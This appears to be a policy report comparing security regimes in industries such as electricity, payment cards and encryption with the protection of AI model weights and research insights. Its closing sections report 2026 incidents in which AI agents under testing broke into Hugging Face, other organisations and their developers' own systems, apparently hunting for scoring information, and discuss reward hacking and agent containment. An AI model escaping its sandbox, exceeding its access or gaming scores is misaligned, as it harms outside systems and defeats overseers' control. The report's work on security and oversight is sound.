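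Nuclear material is also much easier to keep track of than model weights. In 2005 the NRC let a power company test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium under looser security rules than plutonium normally requires, because it judged that the fuel would not attract thieves at the reactor site. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and a thief would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. An inspector can also count the assemblies to see whether one is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft, and the thief can then make unlimited copies.

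Even uranium and plutonium are difficult to control once countries trade in nuclear technology. *Nuclear Energy* (Holt, 2026) reports that proposals to build reactors in several countries without nuclear power, including in the Middle East, have raised doubts about how well international controls work. In AI, the nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which is scarce and can be counted. Chip controls can make it harder to train a frontier model, but they do much less to stop someone from running a stolen one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

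### Contractors that hold government secrets

Companies that design weapons or intelligence systems often need classified information, and a foreign spy may find it easier to steal from them than from the government. The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush established by executive order in 1993, sets detailed rules for how contractors must protect this information. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, oversees the contractors. They carry out the security measures themselves and can generally recover the cost through the contract price. A company that breaks the rules may lose its access to classified work, and anyone who deliberately mishandles secrets can go to prison.

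The programme applies common protections to many companies, but there is no public measure of how many thefts it has prevented. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules were easy to follow because they left little room for interpretation. Other interviewees thought such rules were too rigid, or encouraged firms to tick boxes without thinking about security as a whole.

A related Pentagon scheme shows why someone needs to check contractors' security. The Pentagon at first let contractors with sensitive but unclassified information certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The Pentagon now requires many of these contractors to pass an independent assessment.

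The government can impose strict conditions on contractors because it owns the secrets and pays for the work. But AI developers own their model weights and may have no classified contracts. Applying the same rules to them would also make staffing difficult, because security clearances normally go only to US citizens and the developers hire many researchers from abroad. The programme still offers useful experience in vetting employees and limiting what each can see.

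### Chemical plants

Terrorists could attack a chemical plant to release toxic gas, or steal its chemicals to make explosives. According to figures that Mitch and colleagues cite, more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The state led on security here, but the industry was already old when the government introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The programme applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. The owners paid for the protection, and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed their security plans.

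Under CFATS, owners had to meet 18 standards but could decide how. A factory might put up a fence, for example, while a university with a small chemical store could control access to one building. Flexible standards like these still depend on an agency with the time and expertise to keep its advice up to date, although they should age better than detailed instructions. CFATS's cybersecurity guidance went unrevised for more than a decade, and some owners found that the standards no longer applied well to them.

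In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, and the department could no longer enforce it, even though the chemicals were still dangerous. Expiry dates are risky for an agency's basic power to inspect and enforce, though they may suit detailed technical rules.

CFATS also depended on the hazard being in a known place. Officials could choose which plants to regulate by the quantity of a chemical on site, and a release most endangered people nearby. A threshold based on computing power could identify AI developers in the same way, but a stolen model can do harm far from the data centre it was stolen from.

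### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to continue. They recommended that laboratories match their precautions to the estimated risk. They proposed using both physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

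The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Universities had to set up committees to check the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Public research money therefore paid for much of the protection and gave the government the power to enforce the rules. Private companies did not have to comply, but many did.

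NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The research continued and caused no known outbreak of disease, though this may be due more to the low risk of the experiments than to the guidelines. The most useful precedent for AI is that NIH started with strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in.

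Asilomar is a weaker guide to AI security than its fame suggests. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda and focused on accidents, so the precautions were not designed to stop a determined thief. NIH could also influence most of the field because it funded so much of the research, whereas private companies fund the leading work in AI and would hardly be affected by losing a government grant.

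### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government feared that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption that its agencies could not break, so it classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it. In practice, firms could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers at the institutions where he worked.

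At home, the Clinton administration tried a different approach, announcing the Clipper chip in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it for use in telephones and similar devices. The chip used strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of its key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, and few customers wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the part that gave the government access.

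The administration abandoned Clipper, moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and removed most of the remaining export limits on consumer products in 2000. The old policy had become hard to sustain. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption that American companies could not, and anyone could copy the software over the internet. Supporters of one popular program published its code as a book. Some federal courts began to treat code as speech, which cast doubt on whether the government could restrict its publication. Businesses also needed strong encryption to make online shopping safe.

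Export controls on encryption caused software companies to lose sales and spend money on separate versions for foreign customers. Government officials checked the products before export. The policy probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for a time, but left customers with weaker protection. The damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the weak encryption designed for export in the 1990s.

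A government cannot realistically recall published model weights, just as it cannot recall published encryption software. But governments have more opportunity to control who can make a frontier model than they ever had with encryption, because training one takes an enormous number of advanced chips, while a capable programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer.

The government's aims also matter. With encryption, officials wanted a way around the protection that customers were buying, so each side had reason to resist the other. When the task is to protect model weights from foreign spies, the government and the developer mostly want the same thing. They would disagree more if officials demanded permanent access to the weights, because an attacker might find a way to use that access too.

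## What happened in industries where firms led first?

Power companies, card networks, software makers and airlines all handled much of their own security before governments demanded more. Congress took over airport screening within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and made the power companies' voluntary rules binding two years after the 2003 blackout. The card networks could enforce their standard without a new law, because they could cut off anyone who ignored it. American software makers still set most of their own standards. By contrast, Congress acted on health records before any disaster, but left the regulator short of staff.

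### Electricity

In November 1965, a power failure that started in Ontario left over 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity, according to Mitch and colleagues. It spread so far because the power companies had connected their networks. David Cook, a lawyer for the industry body NERC, later told the US Senate that the generators on a network are like riders on a tandem bicycle, where one has to work harder if the other stops pedalling (*Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook*, 2001). In 1996, a tree touched a power line in Idaho and started an outage that reached San Francisco and Los Angeles.

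After the 1965 blackout, Congress considered a bill to give a federal agency the central role in keeping the grid reliable. The bill failed, and in 1968 the industry formed NERC instead. NERC wrote the standards, and the power companies paid for and carried out the work. One basic rule was to run the grid so it could survive losing its largest line or generator, which sometimes limited how much power a company could sell. NERC could not punish a company that ignored the rules. The system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a paper by lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC.

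Cook told the Senate that this arrangement had worked very well for more than thirty years. As NERC's general counsel, he had a reason to praise it, but he was also asking Congress to replace it. Electricity markets were opening to competition, so companies that used to cooperate had become rivals, and many could no longer count on recovering the cost of reliable operation from their customers. In the summer of 2000, some operators left equipment loaded above its known safe limits for long periods. Some companies had decided that breaking the rules cost less than following them, although the whole network shared the risk.

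NERC had anticipated the problem. In December 1997 a panel it convened recommended mandatory standards, and a task force for the Energy Department reached a similar conclusion. Both wanted an industry body to write and enforce the rules under federal supervision, as in the securities industry. In February 1999 NERC's board approved a draft law with broad industry support. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed. First and Faugust report that the balance between state and federal responsibilities was among the most contentious points.

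On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, lasted up to four days in some parts of the United States and cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). *Support Surges for Electricity Reliability* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reported that support for NERC's proposal was growing in Congress within three weeks, although nobody yet knew whether breaches of the voluntary rules had contributed to the blackout. Investigators later found that breaches had contributed. The task force's most urgent recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

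Congress did so in August 2005, using NERC's text almost word for word. NERC still writes the standards, but FERC must approve them and can order changes. NERC can also fine companies, under FERC's supervision. FERC needed about eighteen months to create a new office, write its own rules, certify NERC and approve the first 83 standards.

The 2003 blackout gave Congress a reason to pass a proposal that was already written. If nobody had prepared one, the law would probably have taken longer or been worse. But making the standards legally binding did not guarantee that they were strict enough. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. The blackout was also an accident, so the case is better evidence about getting companies to follow rules than about stopping attackers.

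### Payment cards

Card companies had a direct interest in security because widespread fraud threatened their business. Visa set up its own security programme for merchants in 2001. In 2004 the major card companies agreed on a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements.

The card companies set a security standard and enforce it through contracts, as *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes. To keep the account through which it accepts cards, a shop has to show its bank that it complies. The bank in turn has to show the card companies that it complies, or it may lose its membership. Shops and banks do the work of complying and pay for it. Outside firms check most shops by scanning their websites remotely. Shops also fill in a questionnaire about their own security, but only the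 largest always need an on-site audit.

Rahaman and colleagues tested how well the scans work. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the industry's standards council. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. The researchers then fixed only what each company told them to fix, and all six companies certified the shop. When the four approved companies certified it, the shop still had between 7 and 18 detectable flaws. None of the six scanners detected that an attacker could interfere with the shop's database by typing commands into its login forms.

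The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping websites with a simpler tool of their own and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They didn't study on-site audits, which might find more flaws, but audits don't guarantee security either. In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which had been certified as compliant.

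One likely reason the checks are weak is that the shop chooses and pays the scanning company. Prices in the study ranged from about $240 to $2,995 a year, and a shop that only wants the certificate has little reason to pay for a scanner that finds more problems. The card companies have plenty of power to punish a shop that fails, but that is of little use if the shop passes when it shouldn't.

### Software and the internet

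In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, and it slowed machines down by running too many copies of itself. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the network.

Administrators struggled to coordinate their response, partly because some had disconnected from the network they normally used to communicate. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre, known as CERT, collected reports of flaws and warned users about them, but it could not order software makers to fix them.

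The makers had little legal reason to do more. They usually licensed their software "as is" and limited how much a customer could claim if it failed, and American courts have generally upheld such terms. A factory that lost a week's production because of a software flaw would normally bear the loss itself.

Pressure from customers was more effective. In 2001 two self-copying programs, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software and damaged the company's reputation. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft stopped most development work on Windows for about two months while its engineers took security training and searched the code for flaws. In 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that turned on the built-in firewall by default, which protected many people who would never have turned it on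 themselves.

A dominant supplier can therefore raise the security of a whole market quickly, without waiting for a law, but it can also let its standards slip. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that proves a user's identity, to read the email of senior US officials. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

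CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, began a campaign in April 2023 to persuade software makers to make their products "secure by design". For example, it wanted them to stop selling products with default passwords that attackers could look up. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to make progress on seven goals within a year, and many more joined later. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalties. *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, a CyberScoop article by two security executives, describes the pledge as a sign that federal leaders expected private industry to carry most of the burden.

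The campaign lost momentum after the change of administration in 2025. Two of the officials who had led it left CISA that spring. In January, President Biden had ordered agencies to start requiring software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development, but President Trump removed that requirement in June. Biden's 2023 cyber strategy had also called for a law to stop large software makers from disclaiming all liability. Congress did not pass one before he left office. The European Union, by contrast, adopted binding security requirements for software and connected devices in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024.

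### Airport screening

Airlines in the United States began screening all passengers in 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it after a series of hijackings. The FAA set the standard and tested the checkpoints. The airlines paid for screening and usually hired contractors to do it. Screening brought in no revenue, so they tended to choose cheap contractors, who paid low wages. At many large airports, the equivalent of the entire screening staff left every year.

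The government knew the results were poor. In FAA tests, screeners missed 13 per cent of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. But airlines kept running the checkpoints until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ten weeks later, President George W. Bush signed a law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose employees replaced the contractors at almost all airports within a year.

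The September 11 attacks were weaker evidence against private screeners than Congress's quick decision to replace them suggests. Federal rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even perfect screening under those rules might not have stopped the hijackers. Federal screeners have also performed badly. According to press reports in 2015, undercover testers got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That doesn't prove federal screening is worse, since the tests may have been harder than those private screeners faced. A few airports, including San Francisco's, still use private screeners under TSA contracts and standards, so a government can control screening without employing the screeners.

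### Health records

Hospitals and insurers largely decided for themselves how to protect patients' electronic records until the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 required national standards. Mitch and colleagues link the rules to the move from paper to electronic records rather than to a particular disaster. The government sets the standards, and the organisations that hold the records implement them at their own expense. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is responsible for checking that they comply.

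The office has struggled to do this. It had 130 investigators in 2010, 60 in 2022 and 91 in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, the complaints it received each year, which also cover civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401. The office gave these figures in its reply to an audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). It also reported that large data breaches had risen from 2 to 721 a year, but the starting figure probably exaggerates the increase. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, counts around 200 large breaches a year in 2010 and 2011 and 745 in 2023. Criminals also became much more active in those years, so the loss of investigators may have caused little of the increase in breaches.

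In 2016 and 2017 the office audited 207 organisations but assessed just 8 of the rules' 180 requirements. None of the 8 dealt with physical or technical protection, such as locks or access controls. The office carried out no audits in the following three years. It blamed a lack of money and said its repeated requests for more had failed.

More money would not have solved everything. When the inspectors recommended that the office make sure organisations fixed the problems found in audits, the office replied that it had no power to do so. Organisations took part in the audits voluntarily, and an organisation under investigation could pay a fine instead of correcting the problem.

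### Was a disaster necessary?

The time it took to change who led, or how firmly they led, varied from a few months to several years.

| Industry | What prompted the change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The 2003 blackout | Two years after the blackout, but almost eight after NERC's panel asked for binding rules |
| Payment cards | Widespread fraud | About three years from Visa's own programme to a common standard |
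| Software | The attacks of 2001 | About four months until Microsoft changed its priorities; no general US law followed |
| Airport screening | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Ten weeks to pass the law and a year to replace the screeners |
| Health records | The move to electronic records | Almost nine years from the 1996 law until most organisations had to meet its security rules |

Congress acted on electricity and airports only after disasters, even though it had known about the weaknesses for years. Card companies acted without one because fraud was already hurting their business and they could impose a standard through existing contracts. HIPAA shows that Congress can also pass a law before a disaster, but there may then be less pressure to pay for enforcement. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and all five come from industries where something eventually changed.

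A disaster also tends to focus attention on whatever has just gone wrong. After the September 11 attacks, Congress had to decide in ten weeks, and it replaced the airport screeners although the rules allowing small knives on board were at least as much to blame. After the 2003 blackout, it already had NERC's proposal, so it could correct a general weakness in how the electricity industry enforced its rules. Governments that expect to act on AI only after a serious incident would benefit from having a proposal ready.

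### How AI compares

Voluntary rules worked reasonably well for decades while power companies mostly served separate areas and could usually pass the cost of reliability on to their customers. More companies broke the rules once competition arrived and recovering costs became less certain. AI developers have competed for customers, staff and investment from the start, so there is less reason to expect peer pressure to work for thirty years in AI.

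AI shares some of the grid's interdependence, because a state attacker that wants a frontier model can steal one from the least secure developer, however well the others protect theirs. But a power company that ignores the rules can black out its neighbours, which gives them a reason to put pressure on it. AI developers have less reason to put pressure on a rival with weak security, because the theft of its weights does them no such immediate damage.

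A few dominant suppliers could play the role in AI that card companies play in payments. Most developers depend on a small number of cloud companies and chip makers, which could refuse to serve a developer that failed a security audit. But these suppliers have less incentive to act than card companies, which lose money and trust to fraud. A cloud company may lose very little when someone steals a customer's model. Several of the largest cloud companies also build their own models or own shares in developers. They might hesitate to cut off a partner, and they might be accused of unfairness if they cut off a rival.

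Checking security should be easier in AI than in payments. The card industry relies on remote scans because it has to check huge numbers of small shops. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could visit all of them and test their defences directly. An independent body could choose the inspectors and bill the developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient inspector.

The greatest difference may be how easily the public can see a failure. The 2003 blackout was obvious to everyone who lost power, but a developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights. Attacks by AI agents are more likely to be discovered, because another organisation is the victim and can report them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. If governments wait for a visible disaster, they may end up with strict rules for agents but weak rules on the theft of weights.

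## What must the largest AI developers secure themselves?

The largest AI developers must protect their model weights and research ideas from theft and prevent their agents from harming others. They are responsible for doing this work, with some government help on staff vetting and attack tests. No public audit shows where any leading developer stands on RAND's scale of security levels. In 2026, several developers found that their agents had broken into systems without permission.

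### RAND's scale for protecting weights

By 2024 several developers had published safety policies that promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, but outsiders had no common way to judge those promises. RAND tried to supply one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 ways someone might steal weights, such as using stolen passwords, exploiting software flaws, tampering with hardware and bribing employees.

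The researchers listed a route if they could find a real attack of that kind on some digital system. They also included a few that experts expected to become practical soon, or that several experts said states had already used in secret. The experts then judged how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so the scores reflect informed opinion rather than tests of defences.

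Each of the five levels includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One capable amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Access controls, prompt software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Thorough use of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and outside tests |
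| SL3 | A criminal group of about ten with several months and up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Weights on a few closely controlled machines, fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | A routine state operation with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Confidential computing, strict physical security, tight limits on how much data can leave |
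| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, special hardware that never releases the weights, much stricter checks on suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 protect the company as a whole, much as a bank or a software firm would protect itself. From SL3 up, the work focuses on the model weights. Most employees need to use a model but don't need to read its weights, so the developer can let them send it questions while blocking any request for the weight file.

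Model weights are large files, so developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the hardware. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes about 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. Ordinary customers would hardly notice this limit on a single machine, because most answers are short text. A patient thief might still take the file in small pieces, so the limit works best when someone also monitors the traffic.

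SL5 is harder to achieve because customers need online access to a commercial model, so a developer can keep the weights on an isolated network only while it trains and studies the model. The attacker's budget also grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, a larger increase than from SL3 to SL4.

The usual estimate, from RAND's work in 2024, is that reaching SL5 takes about five years. On that estimate, developers could reach it in 2029 only if they had started at once, as RAND urged. The estimate is a judgement about how long new hardware and secure facilities take to develop. There is no finished example to compare it with, because no developer has publicly shown that it meets SL5.

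The scale also measures only one part of security. RAND limited the study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out misuse by paying customers, which calls for other measures such as gated access. It also did not set out to grade how well a developer contains its own agents, so a company could in principle reach SL5 and still run a careless test that damaged someone else's systems.

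### Ideas that fit in a researcher's head

A thief who can learn how to make a better model may not need the weights. Linwei Ding, for instance, stole documents rather than weights from Google. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND scale to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper.

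Better algorithms are valuable because they save computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold reduction each year. If the trend held, a rival that stole two years of such progress could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. That would partly make up for a shortage of advanced chips, which is one reason governments, as well as the companies, care about these thefts.

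Insights are harder to guard than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a single sentence can sometimes reveal the main point, so limiting how much data leaves the building does little to protect them. The study lists 44 ways they can leak. The experts rated approaches through people, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also leak an insight by accident, by saying too much at a conference or over dinner.

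The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their job requires. For example, the engineers who keep a training run going may need to know how much memory a new technique uses, but not why it works. If one of them takes a job with a rival or answers a recruiter's questions too freely, they can reveal less of the secret. Compartmentalisation also means that fewer laptops hold the full details.

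Insight security levels run from ISL1 to ISL5, and companies divide information more strictly from ISL2 upwards. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good general practice. At ISL3 a company formally classifies its information, separates its networks, checks its suppliers and runs a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 can require closed facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, staff vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need government help with some of this, and expect the restrictions to interfere with daily research more than equally strict protection of weights does.

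The framework lets companies choose different security levels for their weights and their insights. A developer might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are mainly after the weights. Leaving this choice to the company is sensible for commercial secrets, but less so for an insight that would help an attacker build something dangerous, because the company would not bear most of the harm.

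### Where do the leading developers stand?

Published estimates mostly put the leading developers at around SL2 or SL3. They rest on outsiders' judgement or on the companies' own word.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at SL2 on RAND's scale of security levels. They based this on their reading of the industry, not on an inspection of any company. A month later, Anthropic announced a stricter security standard for its newest model. It meant the standard to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That sounds close to SL3, but it was Anthropic's description of its own work. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this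 does not show that it has met them.

The most recent of these judgements, from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2026, is cautious. They write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower insight levels, and that companies could probably start on ISL3 straight away. They drew on expert discussions, published literature and an analysis of gaps in existing guidance. All of this fits the view Brundage reported in January 2025, that the leading developers were years away from withstanding well-resourced states.

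The companies' policies give a regulator something to check, but they are of limited help because they can't replace the check itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists promises that recur across the industry, such as halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models covered by the European Union's AI Act.

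More outside organisations are gaining access to AI developers' models and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named four organisations in November 2026 that would have extensive access of this kind. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will assess whether models behave as intended, known as alignment, and how OpenAI monitors them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Their reports are still to come, and none of the four has been assigned to audit how well OpenAI protects its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

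On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. This could find serious flaws, but OpenAI chose the firm itself, much as shops in the payment card industry choose the companies that scan them. An outside test would be more convincing if the company could not choose the tester or withhold the result.

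### What happened when agents got out

The best direct evidence about developers' defences in 2026 comes from their own agents. In July, models taking a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had reduced some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

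The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated it and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and they seemed mostly to be looking for information on how the test was scored.

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, and has said it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face informed it. The immediate damage was limited, but a hospital or a power company facing a similar attack might have had less time to work out what was happening.

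OpenAI's agents later also hacked an Australian government website, ITPro reports. On 16 November California sued the company, claiming that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these allegations, and "loss of control" may cover anything from a stray web request to a serious break-in.

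California alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which also matters for the theft of weights. If this is true, a human intruder with similar skills who got into the same research environment might have done the same. The episode would then be evidence against a high security level in that part of the company, however well the weights themselves were protected.

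Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth case.

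Anthropic had already tightened its procedures before those disclosures. When it developed Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before employees could use the model's agents more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour still appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. A short review can miss what an agent does over a long task, and it can't prevent an accident in an earlier test.

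Less is public about the other large developers. KPBS reports that Meta has said its AI systems also hacked into places they should not have. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A delay gives engineers time, but outsiders cannot learn from it what they changed. OpenAI's spokesman said "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge. He named no other company, but the phrase would include Google.

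### Careless testing or a new kind of problem?

Satya Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the failures happened because developers ran the models in faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them. He says cybersecurity standards that have existed for years would have prevented the failures, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

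OpenAI's repairs partly support this explanation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights and separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly. It was also improving its security logs. All of these measures would be familiar to a bank's security department. According to KPBS, OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Anthropic's errors in setting up its tests also give this explanation some support.

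OpenAI accepts that its security had gaps but says that sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) is not enough on its own for highly capable models. It made a broader claim when it increased its rewards for people who report security flaws, which TechRadar quoted in the headline *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because a problem that the whole industry faces sounds more excusable than a failure to follow known rules. But the events of September give the claim some support. After OpenAI had spent weeks working on its defences, a research model still exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

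Good practice may not be enough when a developer runs many test environments. Suppose a developer runs 500, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that a capable agent will find and exploit to escape. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. Better practice that reduces the rate of mistakes to 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to about 39 per cent. If monitoring also catches nine out of ten escapes, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed falls to about 5 per cent.

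These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are often related because many environments share the same software. Still, the example suggests that Thallam and OpenAI are both partly right. Ordinary security makes most of the difference there, and developers had the least excuse to neglect it. Monitoring also matters because a company that runs enough tests will eventually make a mistake, and a capable agent may search for it much more persistently than an ordinary program would.

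Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, says that behaviour like the agents' attempts to get out comes from training that rewards high scores. In his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he explains that models trained this way increasingly cheat to get those scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he was speaking for himself.

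The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a commentary by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still regards them as dangerous, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The developer has to isolate an agent, watch it and be able to stop it, whether the agent "wants" a high score or merely produces the actions that training rewarded. Christiano's account affects how long these precautions will be necessary, because if he is right about the training, better-configured tests will contain the behaviour without removing its source.

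The choice of explanation also affects who can write the standard. A regulator could use existing guidance to write requirements for separating networks and limiting access, with little help from the developers. Requirements for monitoring AI agents are harder for outsiders to write, because the developers are still inventing the methods.

### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI has described its changes in more detail than the other developers have described theirs, but nearly everything known about OpenAI's changes comes from the company. The July attack came during testing, but OpenAI's written policy before then, the *Preparedness Framework*, focused on what had to be in place before release. It required safeguards for dangerous abilities during development only if a model reached "Critical", the policy's highest threshold.

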